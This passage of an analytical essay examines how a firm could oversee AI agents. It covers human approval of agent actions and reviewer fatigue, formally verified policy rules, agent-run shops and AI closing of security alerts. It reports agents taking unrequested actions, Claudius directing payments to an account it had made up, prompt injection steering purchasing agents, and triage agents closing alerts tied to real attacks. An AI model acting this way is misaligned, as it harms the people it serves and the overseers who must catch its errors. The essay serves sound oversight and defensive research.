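Two minutes may be too little time to review a request. *Better Bill GPT* (Whitehouse, Lincoln and colleagues, 2025) timed lawyers and billing specialists as they checked law firms' invoices against a client's billing rules. The three groups of reviewers averaged 195 to 317 seconds per invoice. At those speeds, reviewing 10,000 requests would take 78 to 126 people, and reviewing only the 200 escalated ones would take two or three.

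The reviewers also made many mistakes, which hiring more people would not fix. Their decisions to approve or dispute an invoice scored 0.68 to 0.72 against an expert panel's, where 1 is perfect, while six AI models scored 0.82 to 0.92. However, the researchers work for a company that sells software for this task, and the reviewers lacked the background they would normally have on each legal case.

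Plans for human review often assume that reviewers catch a larger share of errors than people supervising agents have caught in experiments. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), for instance, simulates checks on US food-benefit payments and assumes that reviewers correct 80% of the real errors they examine.

### One dangerous command in each session

Anthropic published the largest of these experiments in August 2026, a week before it began making auto mode the default. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what.

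Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage. The testers refused the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

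The right-hand column is relevant to a company that wants a person to check commands after a model reviewer. The testers refused six of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed, which would have raised the total caught from 937 to 943.

Testers also did worse as sessions went on. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Even if a company kept all its reviewers fresh, they would still approve about five in six dangerous commands if they performed like the testers did early on.

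There are good reasons not to apply these numbers directly to Brackwell. Anthropic was testing its own product. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they would have lost nothing if a file were deleted, whereas a clerk who releases $7,790 to a fraudster may have to explain it to the finance manager. Shell commands are also harder to read than a payee and an amount, but these commands were clearly dangerous, while a fraudster designs an invoice to look ordinary. I expect some of these differences to raise the catch rate for payments and others to lower it, and the experiment cannot show whether the rate would be higher or lower overall.

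Anthropic also didn't report how often the testers refused harmless commands, so the experiment shows how many dangerous commands they missed but not how well they told dangerous commands from safe ones.

### What a 97% approval rate means

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many people click without reading. That may well be true, but the approval rate, like a low override rate, is weak evidence unless we know how many of the requests should have been refused.

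Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. This could mean that people pay attention when a question is large enough to deserve it. If so, Brackwell should ask a manager to approve a month's purchasing plan instead of asking about each box of seals.

But there are other explanations. Rejecting a plan is a normal way of asking for a different one, and often has nothing to do with danger. Plans may also be wrong more often than commands. Users who ask for a plan may be more careful, or may be doing more important work.

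A plan is also usually easier to understand than an individual command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of incidents involving agents and files, and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 reports the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt didn't make the command's effects clear. A command such as "python3 setup.py" looks routine but runs whatever the script contains, so even an attentive user could approve a harmful action without realising it.

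For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. How closely practitioners checked an agent depended on their trust in it, the importance of the task, time pressure and the possible consequences. The researchers advise against treating repeated approvals as a sign of a stable preference, because they may reflect fatigue. If Brackwell's manager approves 50 orders for seals in a row, that is weak evidence that the manager wants a rule to approve later ones automatically.

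### Asking less often

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested more directly whether fewer requests lead to better decisions. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and purchases. The agent attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for.

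One group decided on all 18 actions. For another group, a model approved eight of the legitimate actions and left the person to decide on the other ten, including all seven unrequested ones. The first group blocked 59.6% of the unrequested actions and the second blocked 53.9%. The groups had only 34 and 44 people, so the difference could easily be chance, but there is no sign that the shorter list helped people catch unrequested actions. The second group did spend longer on each request, about 12 seconds compared with 8.

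| Unrequested action | Approved by people asked about 18 actions | Approved by people asked about 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% |
| Delete an old work timesheet permanently | 35% | 36% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 39% |
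| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% |

Some of these approvals were probably not mistakes, since many people would welcome the call to the airport. Participants caught far more than Anthropic's testers did, perhaps because the prompts described each action in plain language and more than a third of the actions were unrequested. By comparison, Brackwell's clerks might see one bad invoice in 200. Eighteen requests are also too few to test the decline that Anthropic saw after 50.

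A third group wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved 67% of the unrequested actions that reached them, compared with 40% in the group that saw everything. Yan can't explain the difference, and recruited part of this group later than the others. People in all three groups reported feeling in control, so Brackwell shouldn't judge its review process by whether reviewers feel in control.

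Asking people to review an action at the right moment may matter more than asking them rarely. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people watching an agent use websites tended to accept its choices passively, but almost always examined an action when the system explicitly asked them to, for example before placing an order. Someone who examines an order may still miss that it lists the wrong seals.

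### Reviewing larger pieces of work

If people review larger choices more carefully, they should do well when they check an agent's finished work. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) had 36 people complete a series of programming tasks with an agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a defect but passed the automatic checks. The instructions included a warning that these checks covered only basic functions.

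Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 such defects, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Time spent was a much better guide than confidence to whether they had found the defect. They averaged 10.8 minutes when they found it and 5.8 when they didn't. Advanced programmers resolved 57% of the defects and beginners 17%, though those groups had only seven and six people.

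I find the passed checks most relevant to Brackwell, because a clerk may likewise take a cleared three-way match to mean that nothing is wrong with an invoice.

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents in real work. Their approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of their reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Comments per review were 22% lower in the last tenth of their reviews than in the first. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so reviewers were not becoming more lenient in general.

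Yu and colleagues think habit explains the extra approvals better than justified trust does, because reviewers also commented less. I am not convinced, since better code would attract fewer comments too. The researchers did not directly measure whether the code improved, and they acknowledge that the extra approvals could be reasonable if it did.

### Financial decisions

I know of no experiment that repeats Anthropic's design with real payments. The closest evidence concerns people who receive a recommendation from an AI system and then decide for themselves.

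In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to choose between applicants for jobs or loans. Some participants received advice from an AI that used gender and nationality, and others from an AI that ignored both. The researchers told participants which kind they had and warned that relying on the first could lead them to discriminate. Participants were equally likely to follow either AI's advice.

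Inattention doesn't fully explain this, because participants also had a financial reason to follow the discriminatory AI. They earned more if the applicant they chose performed well, and that AI predicted performance more accurately. In interviews, they said they would put their company's interests above their own view of fairness. A Brackwell clerk whose manager rewards fast payment might approve a doubtful invoice for similar reasons, even after reading every line.

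AI advice can also make reviewers more accurate. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested it on debt lawsuits in which the defendant had not responded. Accuracy rose from 78% to 87% on the check that unaided reviewers found hardest, which concerned the last payment date and the time limit for suing. But reviewers tended to rely too much on the AI's recommendations when these were wrong, which is when Brackwell most needs a human reviewer.

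### The older research

In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation" in which operators get less practice as a system does more by itself, and so are less prepared when it fails. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply this to AI agents and argue that supervising them wears down the skills people need to supervise them.

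Later experiments found automation bias in several professions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a 2020 study in which dermatologists became less accurate after seeing an AI's wrong answer. But *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in the courts, reports that in one trial of an algorithm, judges departed from its recommendations 30% of the time. The review also describes a 2019 experiment by Ben Green and Yiling Chen in which algorithmic advice made people's predictions more accurate, but still less accurate than the algorithm's own. People can therefore make a system's decisions worse by overriding good advice as well as by accepting bad advice.

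In 2022, Green examined 41 policies that required human oversight of government algorithms and argued that the evidence suggested people couldn't provide the oversight these policies relied on. In his view, the policies gave false reassurance and let agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for faulty systems. He proposed requiring agencies to produce evidence that a form of oversight works before relying on it.

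### Can better design rescue manual review?

Supporters of manual review can reply that most of these experiments tested bad versions of it. Nobody should have to approve 50 commands in a row, and a company could send reviewers fewer requests, rotate them, monitor their decisions and test them with planted errors. These proposals are sensible, but the evidence for them is uneven.

**Fewer requests.** This certainly solves the capacity problem. Whether it makes people more accurate is less clear. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who is perfect for the first *C* requests and then tires. After *n* requests, the chance of catching a dangerous action is

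*r* = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *n* − *C*))

With *C* = 50, the reviewer's chance of catching a dangerous action falls to its minimum of 20% after 90 requests. When this reviewer saw every action, 39% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 22% when the reviewer saw 72% of actions. So reviewing less can be safer if reviewers tire this way. Turan chose the curve without measuring anyone, and Anthropic's testers started at 17%, so preventing fatigue could help them much less.

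Fatigue may not be why people miss harmful requests. *Approval fatigue is agent governance's next attack surface* (2026), by the software vendor WorkOS, describes a large study of healthcare professionals that found no credible evidence that their decisions got worse as they made more of them. WorkOS suggests that people form a habit of approving when requests are frequent and similar. If that is right, giving clerks breaks won't help much, and Brackwell would do better to stop sending them long runs of nearly identical invoices.

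Mitchell and colleagues and Yu and colleagues both recommend rotating reviewers, but neither group tested it. Yu's data offer some indirect support, because the rise in approvals tracked each reviewer's own experience more closely than calendar time. But rotation could replace someone who knows the suppliers with someone who doesn't, and in Dissanayake's experiment the more skilled participants caught more.

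**Measured override rates.** Measuring how often reviewers reject requests may reveal a change, but I found no experiment showing that it makes reviewers more accurate. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance and that people may adjust their work to improve the measured rate. For example, a clerk who knows that a low override rate looks lazy can reject a few good invoices each week to raise it. Measuring review time as well is useful because it was strongly linked to success in Dissanayake's experiment, although a clerk can leave an invoice open while doing something else.

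**Planted test cases.** Brackwell could insert fake bad invoices, with payment disabled, and see who approves them. This is the only one of the four methods that directly measures how often clerks catch bad invoices, because Brackwell knows which ones are bad. If a clerk catches 10 of 20, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 70%. Narrowing that to between 40% and 60% takes about 100 fake invoices.

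It is less clear that planted cases keep people alert. Dissanayake's participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had failed visibly, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came between the visible failure and the defect. If that pattern is real, the effect of a planted error wears off almost at once, but the second figure comes from six people, so I wouldn't rely on it much. Participants also improved from 28% to 51% after seeing their results halfway through. Everyone saw their results, though, so practice might explain the gain.

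Giving reviewers more useful information, a remedy missing from that list, has somewhat better support. Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) describes a field experiment in which some loan evaluators could see the main reasons behind an algorithm's recommendation. These evaluators didn't override the algorithm much more often, but they chose better cases to override, especially where its reasons seemed to contradict each other. Overriding the algorithm too often made decisions worse.

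Explanations don't help people catch every type of error. The FCA's *Credit where credit is due* tested whether consumers could spot errors in AI-assisted credit decisions, and found that the effect of an explanation depended on the type of error. For Brackwell's clerks, the most useful information may simply be that a supplier's bank account changed yesterday and nobody has phoned to check.

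## Whether rules written in advance capture what is wanted

Brackwell's software can enforce every rule correctly and still authorise something that nobody at the company wants. This can happen in four ways.

The recorded facts may be wrong. If a warehouse clerk counts 1,900 seals but types 2,000, the order, delivery record and invoice all match, and Brackwell pays $410 for 100 seals it never received.

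A purchase may be permitted but foolish. Suppose Brackwell uses 500 gaskets of one type a year, and an approved supplier offers a discount on 5,000. The order would cost $9,000, which is under the $10,000 limit, but it would leave Brackwell with ten years' supply.

The rule may be out of date. When diesel was expensive, Brackwell let its payment agent accept fuel surcharges of up to 12% on deliveries. Diesel has since become cheaper, but one haulier still bills 12% and the agent still pays it.

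Finally, the rule may be vague. Software cannot apply "buy at a reasonable price" until somebody defines "reasonable". Brackwell might choose "no more than 10% above the last price paid". A supplier could then raise its price by 10% on every order without breaking the rule, and after five increases the $4.10 seal would cost $6.60.

A second count at the warehouse would catch the missing seals, and a yearly review would catch the surcharge. Foolish purchases are harder to prevent because there are so many kinds of them. Several experiments in which agents bought and sold give some idea of what a rule-writer would have to foresee.

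### An agent runs a shop

In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers by chat. Andon Labs' staff filled the fridge and, without telling Claudius, acted as the wholesaler.

The shop lost money, most steeply on metal cubes, which became popular after an employee jokingly asked for one. Claudius quoted prices without finding out what the cubes cost, then sold them for less than it had paid. For a time it told customers to send money to an account it had made up. It offered employees a 25% discount although they were nearly all of its customers. It announced that it would drop discount codes but was offering them again within days.

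Simple rules could have stopped some of this. Software can refuse any price below cost, or any payment request that names an unknown account. These rules are easier to think of now that Claudius has made the mistakes, though a shopkeeper might well have written the one about cost in advance. Rules that only permit or forbid actions can't prevent other mistakes, such as passing up a good deal, because there is no action to block. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a soft drink that cost $15 online, Claudius said it would keep the request in mind.

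Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase in which Claudius ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item and collect payment before ordering. It also had instructions to research the price and delivery time before answering a request for a new product. Its quotes became higher and its delivery estimates longer, but both were more realistic, and loss-making weeks largely disappeared.

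Anthropic counts this procedure among its most effective changes. The experiment can't show how much it contributed, because the model and tools also changed and customers were growing tired of haggling. The procedure was also only an instruction in the prompt, so the experiment did not test rules enforced outside the agent.

Anthropic also gave Claudius a boss, a second agent called Seymour Cash, but this addition worked less well. Cash told Claudius to keep a profit margin of at least 50% and to get approval for every financial decision. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and each of those gave up all of the revenue from a sale instead of part of it. A company that banned discounts and counted nothing else would have wrongly concluded that it had solved the problem. Cash also approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it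 refused them.

Both agents were also ready to sign a contract fixing the price of 400 pounds of onions for January. At $260, the contract would have passed almost any spending limit, but it would have broken a 1958 US law against onion futures, as an employee pointed out in time. Another time, Claudius believed an employee who said, without evidence, that a whole department had voted for a particular name. A rule that relied on Claudius to count the votes would have been applied to false information.

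### The shops that followed

Andon Labs has since put agents in charge of larger businesses. One agent, Luna, runs a San Francisco shop that opened in April 2026. According to PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI*, it used Claude Sonnet 4.6, a newer model than those used in either phase of Project Vend. Luna started with $100,000 and had $60,000 left by September, according to a reporter's account quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). Shop Association, drawing on the New York Times, says Luna ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and then listed them as merchandise.

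Mona, an AI agent that uses Google's Gemini, runs a café in Stockholm. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) reported in May that the café had made more than $5,700 in sales and had less than $5,000 left of a budget of over $21,000, though much of the spending was on one-time setup costs. In November, *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reported fewer than ten purchases on most days. On many of those days, running the AI cost at least as much as the café took in.

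Rent, setup costs, AI fees and a shortage of customers affect these totals, so they are weak evidence of how well the agents buy. The individual orders are better evidence. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes Andon Labs' account that Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café with no stove and 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, also reports orders of 3,000 rubber gloves and 6,000 napkins. An Andon Labs employee suggested that Mona forgets old orders once they no longer fit in the text the model can consider at one time.

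Cafés normally buy eggs, tomatoes, gloves and napkins, so a spending limit combined with a list of approved wholesalers might have allowed all of these orders. If forgetting caused the glove order, a rule could compensate by comparing each request with current stock and recent purchases, much as reordering software did before AI. The egg order is harder to stop because the rule would have to check ingredients against the kitchen's equipment, and few companies would think to record in their purchasing system that the kitchen has no stove.

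Andon Labs is more positive about the office vending business. Its co-founder Lukas Petersson told Fortune (2026), "I don't actually think humans can do much better." His company runs the machine, and testing his opinion would require a comparison with a human manager.

### Choosing between offers

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) measured how often agents choose badly, which anecdotes from three shops can't show. It used a simulated market, built largely by Microsoft researchers, in which some agents represented customers who wanted a meal or a building contractor and others represented the businesses. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses. A customer's agent could search, ask questions, receive offers and pay.

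The researchers scored each purchase by the customer's gain,

*U* = *VF* − *P*

where *P* is the price, *V* is what the customer would get from having the whole request met, and *F* is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 if it misses any. They set *V* at twice the average price of the items. Suppose a customer wants a meal that costs $20 on average, at a restaurant with parking, so *V* is $40. Paying $18 at a restaurant with parking gains $22. Paying $15 at one without parking loses $15, even though it's cheaper.

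When the software gave each agent the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible total gain for customers, but they did worse when they had to search for themselves. Increasing the number of search results from three to 100 reduced the total gain by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (on its minimal reasoning setting) and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4.

The agents also tended to take the first offer they received, doing so in 60% to 100% of cases depending on the model and market. Brackwell could make its agent wait by requiring three quotes before any order over $1,000, but the agent could still pick the first one. The experiment had no such rule, so it didn't test whether waiting would improve the choice.

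In another test, some businesses added false claims to their descriptions, such as invented awards and reviews. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly all of this, while two smaller models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, paid the dishonest businesses more. Businesses that used prompt injection often received every payment from the weaker models. These models all date from 2025, and later ones may choose better. Even so, a rule that allows orders only from certified suppliers should use a certificate obtained from the body that issued it, because a supplier can write anything in its own description.

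### Negotiating within a limit

Price limits have a weakness when an agent negotiates. If Brackwell lets its ordering agent pay up to $4.50 for a seal, the policy engine can guarantee that the agent never pays more. But a supplier that would have accepted $4.10 may discover the limit and ask for $4.50. The order would then pass every check, even though Brackwell would pay $800 more than it needed to for 2,000 seals.

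The prompt injection in the MIT Sloan-led negotiation study suggests this danger is realistic. Brackwell could keep the limit in the policy engine and withhold it from the agent so that the agent can't reveal the exact figure. The agent might still work out the rough limit from the offers the engine refuses.

There is less evidence from real purchasing. Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone have used AI negotiators, which shows that large companies find them worth deploying. It does not show how much the agents save, or how often they accept a permitted price that an experienced buyer would have refused. Companies that sell these agents benefit from reporting large savings, so a claimed saving means little without a comparison with similar deals that people negotiated.

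### Turning prose into rules

Most company policies begin as ordinary sentences, such as "Don't pay suppliers whose bank details have just changed." To turn this into a rule that software can apply, somebody has to define "just", find the record that holds the date of the change, and decide what happens if the date is missing. AI models can now draft such rules, and other software can check the drafts for certain kinds of mistake.

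ActGov, a system from Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *ActGov*, works as follows.

1. A model reads descriptions of the agent's tools, examples of legitimate tasks and records of past failures, and proposes rules.
2. A solver, which is software that looks for values satisfying a set of logical conditions, searches for a case in which the rules would break a stated safety requirement.
3. If the solver finds one, the model revises the rules and the solver tries again.
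4. Once no such case remains, an administrator reviews the rules before they take effect.

In symbols, the solver looks for facts *r* and a decision *v* such that

*P*(*r*, *v*) and not *A*(*r*, *v*)

where *P* means that the policy gives decision *v* on those facts, and *A* means that the decision meets the safety requirement. Suppose the requirement is Brackwell's 14-day rule on changed bank details, and a draft rule permits immediate payment of urgent invoices. The solver would return an urgent invoice with an account that changed yesterday. A person might read both rules several times without noticing the conflict.

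Zhang and colleagues tested ActGov on AgentDojo and on AgentDyn, where agents often have to act on legitimate information from outsiders while ignoring malicious instructions. They ran both tests with DeepSeek V4 Pro as the agent.

| Rules in force | AgentDyn: tasks completed without an attack | AgentDyn: attacks that succeeded | AgentDojo: tasks completed without an attack | AgentDojo: attacks that succeeded |
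|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 8.6% | 87.8% | 6.1% |
| Developed for the same benchmark | 60.0% | 0.7% | 75.5% | 0% |
| Developed for the other benchmark | 10.0% | 0% | 22.4% | 0% |

The bottom row shows the risk of copying rules from one kind of work to another. The copied rules stopped every attack, but they also stopped most of the work. People helped refine the rules used for the middle row. When models wrote AgentDyn rules without human review and from less training data, the agent completed 28% to 53% of tasks, depending on which model wrote the rules.

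In *VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025), a model writes the policy as a short computer program and lists the conditions the program must meet. The system asks the user about anything ambiguous and runs tests. A separate program called a verifier then tries to prove that, whenever the starting conditions hold, the policy's decision satisfies the required conditions.

VeriGuard reduced the average success rate of a set of simulated attacks to zero, from between 50% and 64% depending on the agent's model. With VeriGuard, agents using Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 63.3% of their tasks, compared with 42.1% when they faced the attacks without it. In a test of access to patient records, VeriGuard made no mistakes. In a test of web tasks, it caught at least 99% of violations, but the rules allowed 5% to 9% of the actions it blocked.

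These results are stronger evidence for VeriGuard as a whole than for its formal proofs. When the researchers added its parts one at a time, successful attacks fell to zero before they added formal verification. Asking a model directly whether each action broke the policy also stopped every attack, though agents then completed fewer tasks on average.

*Type-Checked Compliance* (Rashie, 2026) proposes that financial firms require a proof for every action an AI agent takes. In its design, the Lean-Agent Protocol, a model translates the firm's policies into Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. When an agent requests a trade, software turns the request into a statement, such as "this trade uses no more than 10% of today's available capital". The trade goes ahead only if Lean can verify that the statement follows from the facts and the rules.

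The paper gives no test results for the protocol. The speed it cites, 5 microseconds per check, comes from AWS's work on Cedar.

### What a proof cannot establish

Suppose a Brackwell manager writes "no orders over $10,000" and means the total bill. A model turns this into a rule that limits only the price of the goods. The verifier correctly proves that the rule never allows goods costing more than $10,000. The ordering agent then buys $9,800 of castings with $1,100 of freight, and Brackwell owes $10,900.

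A proof can connect an action to a written rule, or one written rule to another, but no verifier can compare a rule with the manager's intention, because that isn't written anywhere. Miculicich and colleagues acknowledge that VeriGuard's guarantee depends on users confirming that the conditions reflect what they want. Rashie describes a related danger, "formalization drift", in which the translation gives a forbidden action the name of a permitted one, and Lean would then approve the forbidden action. Rashie's conclusion that firms using the protocol would be "absolutely impervious to regulatory violations" therefore doesn't follow.

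A rule that has been proved correct can also produce the wrong decision if it relies on false facts. ActGov and VeriGuard both use a model during operation to extract some facts from text, such as whether an account number came from an untrusted email, and the model can get these wrong.

Checking is still useful, partly because it gives the manager a concrete case to judge. Few purchasing managers can tell from a logical formula that it leaves out freight, but most could see the problem if they were shown an order marked "allowed" for $9,800 of castings and $1,100 of freight.

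### Starting narrow and replaying the past

Defenders of encoded policy can accept all of this and reply that nobody needs to foresee everything. Brackwell can begin with a narrow rule, perhaps covering only the 40 parts it buys every month, from their usual suppliers and in roughly the usual quantities. A person would review anything else, such as a first order of onions or the order for 5,000 gaskets, which is ten times the normal yearly use.

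Before widening the rule, Brackwell can replay past transactions against the new version. It needs each old request and the facts as they stood on the day, since a supplier on today's approved list may not have been on it last March. If raising the Leeds workshop's limit from £500 to £800 would have allowed another 90 orders last year, the manager can read those 90 instead of guessing the effect. If three of them are duplicates, the new version needs another condition.

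Replay is good at finding unintended effects on familiar requests, but a clean result doesn't rule out errors. If Brackwell replays a month's 3,000 invoices and finds no bad payment among those the rule allows, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 3/3,000, or one in 1,000, which would mean up to 36 bad payments a year. The estimate assumes that somebody correctly identified the bad invoices in the old records and that next year's invoices will resemble last year's.

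The last assumption is doubtful when an agent takes over from people. Brackwell's old orders came from buyers who knew what the company made and would never have ordered eggs without a stove. Replaying those orders cannot show how a rule handles mistakes the buyers never made. An agent may also respond to a refusal by trying something else, and the old records contain no such attempts.

AWS recommends testing the rules on the agent's own requests before enforcing them, which avoids part of this problem. Rashie also proposes that the firm compare the software's verdicts with those of human compliance reviewers, though human verdicts are an imperfect standard because people approve many bad requests. Brackwell would have to keep another safeguard in place during the testing.

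The main drawback of starting with a narrow rule is needless escalation. If the first rule covers 90% of Brackwell's 3,000 monthly orders, a person has to review the other 300, which takes ten hours at two minutes each. If three of those are bad, the reviewer reads 100 orders for every bad one, or 200 for every bad one caught if half are missed. Refusing all orders the rule doesn't cover would save the reviewer's time but block legitimate work, as happened in the ActGov tests and, less severely, with FORGE.

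Brackwell can reduce the load by turning frequent escalations into rules, but it should first check how the approvals turned out, such as whether the workshop used the parts, whether anyone returned them, and whether the same parts were available for less.

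## Whether software can close monitoring alerts on its own

Someone signs in to Brackwell's accounting system as the finance manager at 3 a.m., from a city where Brackwell has no office, and the system raises an alert. The monitoring agent should close the alert if the manager is travelling, but if a thief has the manager's password, closing it leaves the thief free to look around the system.

When the ordering agent makes a mistake, somebody usually notices eventually, because 5,000 gaskets arrive at the warehouse. A wrongly closed alert produces no delivery or invoice, and the log looks the same as if the agent had been right, so Brackwell may not find out for months. *CORTEX* (2025), which describes a team of AI agents for sorting alerts, cites an IBM figure of 241 days to identify and contain a security breach.

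Refusal by default also has to work differently for monitoring alerts. Doing nothing is the cautious choice for a purchase, but doing nothing about an alert can let a theft continue. An alert that no rule covers should therefore stay open and go to a person, which is safe only while that person has time to read it.

### Reading, closing and intervening

A monitoring agent can have the power to read data, close alerts, and intervene, for instance by freezing a payment or cutting a computer off from the network. Each of these powers can go wrong in a different way.

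| Power | What a mistake looks like | Rules that suit it |
|---|---|---|
| Read | The agent leaks data, or obeys instructions that an attacker planted in a log | Broad read-only access, with no way to send data outside |
| Close | Nothing visible happens | A list of alert types the agent may close, and the evidence each one requires |
| Intervene | A supplier waits for its money, or a clerk's computer stops working | Short, reversible holds, and a list of systems that only a person may disconnect |

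*A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) describes a prototype that logged every decision and could escalate or close alerts but otherwise had read-only access. The prototype judged all six test alerts correctly, but six is too few to show much. Read-only access to everything else doesn't make closing alerts safe, so closing them needs a separate permission.

Brackwell could reasonably give software more freedom to freeze payments than to close alerts. Suppose a one-day hold on an honest $7,790 payment costs $20 in staff time and goodwill, and a fraudulent payment is lost entirely. The hold is worthwhile if the chance of fraud is above about one in 390. Suppliers will also complain when their money is late, so Brackwell will hear about wrong freezes. Automatic interruptions are harder to justify when they are expensive. Isolating the computer that runs the pump assembly line could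 stop the factory, and an attacker might trigger the alert for that purpose.

### Many alerts and very few attacks

Companies often send their security alerts to a security operations centre, a team of analysts who watch for attacks. When alerts arrive faster than analysts can investigate them, alert fatigue sets in. Tariq and colleagues reviewed the research on alert fatigue for *ACM Computing Surveys* in 2025, organising it by whether software takes over the analysts' work, assists them or collaborates with them. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) builds on that review. It describes overloaded analysts who suppress whole categories of alert, skim by severity or trust the tool's own risk score, all of which give attackers ways to avoid detection.

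Estimates of how many alerts are false vary widely. *Cutting the Fuse* (2025) reports that a typical company's centre may receive over 17,000 alerts a week and consider more than 51% of them false, with some studies putting the share at 60% to 80%. The 20 practitioners surveyed in *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) confirmed that false alarms were common. Ndichu and colleagues cite measurements from one large centre where only about 0.01% of daily alerts had any link to a real attack.

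Part of the spread comes from differences in what people count as false. A rule may correctly detect that someone copied 4,000 files at midnight, but that person was an administrator making a backup. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) calls this a benign trigger, meaning that the alert is accurate but there is no attack.

The 0.01% figure matters most for software that closes alerts. Suppose Brackwell hires a security firm that handles 19,000 alerts a day for all its customers. About two would relate to real attacks. A detector that caught both, and wrongly flagged only 1% of the rest, would also send analysts 190 harmless alerts. Software that closed every alert unread would be right 99.99% of the time, even though it closed the two that related to attacks. The share of correct decisions is therefore nearly useless, and the firm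 needs to know the miss rate, the share of attack-related alerts that the software closes.

Banks that screen payments for money laundering also have to decide whether to close or escalate alerts, but the error rates below come from computer security and may not apply to banks.

### What happened when AI agents closed alerts

Tsegai and colleagues gave AI agents 1,247 alerts from a four-day recording of a company network during an attack. For each alert, an agent could search the surrounding records before closing or escalating it. The recording included labels for the attacker's actions, and the researchers counted the 225 alerts that matched a labelled event as attack-related.

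Using GPT-4.1, the researchers tried five common ways of organising an agent's work. The best wrongly closed 40.4% of the attack-related alerts and the worst closed 70.2%. The agents were especially bad at interpreting empty searches, which may only mean that the agent looked in the wrong place. One design closed 98.6% of attack-related alerts when its searches returned nothing, compared with 30.3% when at least one search returned a record. Having an agent review its own decision made the results worse. In one design, the review corrected 16 wrong decisions but changed 79 right ones to wrong.

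The researchers then built AIDA, which divides the work among several agents. One plans the searches and proposes a decision, another challenges the proposal without seeing the first one's private reasoning, and a third judges between them. The judge may close an alert only with positive evidence that the activity was harmless or the investigation was complete enough to justify closing it. For the 3 a.m. sign-in, the manager's hotel booking in that city would be positive evidence, while a search that found no other odd sign-ins would not. AIDA missed seven of the 225 attack-related alerts (3.1%) and escalated 18.4% of all alerts.

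That is a large improvement, but the test was easier than it looks. Two detection rules, both for requests that a web server had rejected, produced 220 of the 225 attack-related alerts and none of the harmless ones. A fixed policy of escalating every alert from those two rules would have missed five attack-related alerts, two fewer than AIDA, and escalated no harmless ones. That policy would be useless on a network where customers constantly mistype web addresses, because it would escalate their mistakes too. The test also shows little about quiet attacks, since only two alerts came from the stage when the attacker gained extra privileges. In addition, the researchers designed AIDA after studying failures on these same alerts.

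*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) reports a worse result from two-day test runs that included harmless but unexpected events, such as a holiday and a reorganisation. The model closed about 90% of the false alerts, but it also closed 21 to 31 of the 59 alerts where the evidence it saw included an attack. One attack often sets off several alerts, so wrongly closing one can still leave others open. Even so, 12 to 17 of the 39 detected attacks had no open alert left.

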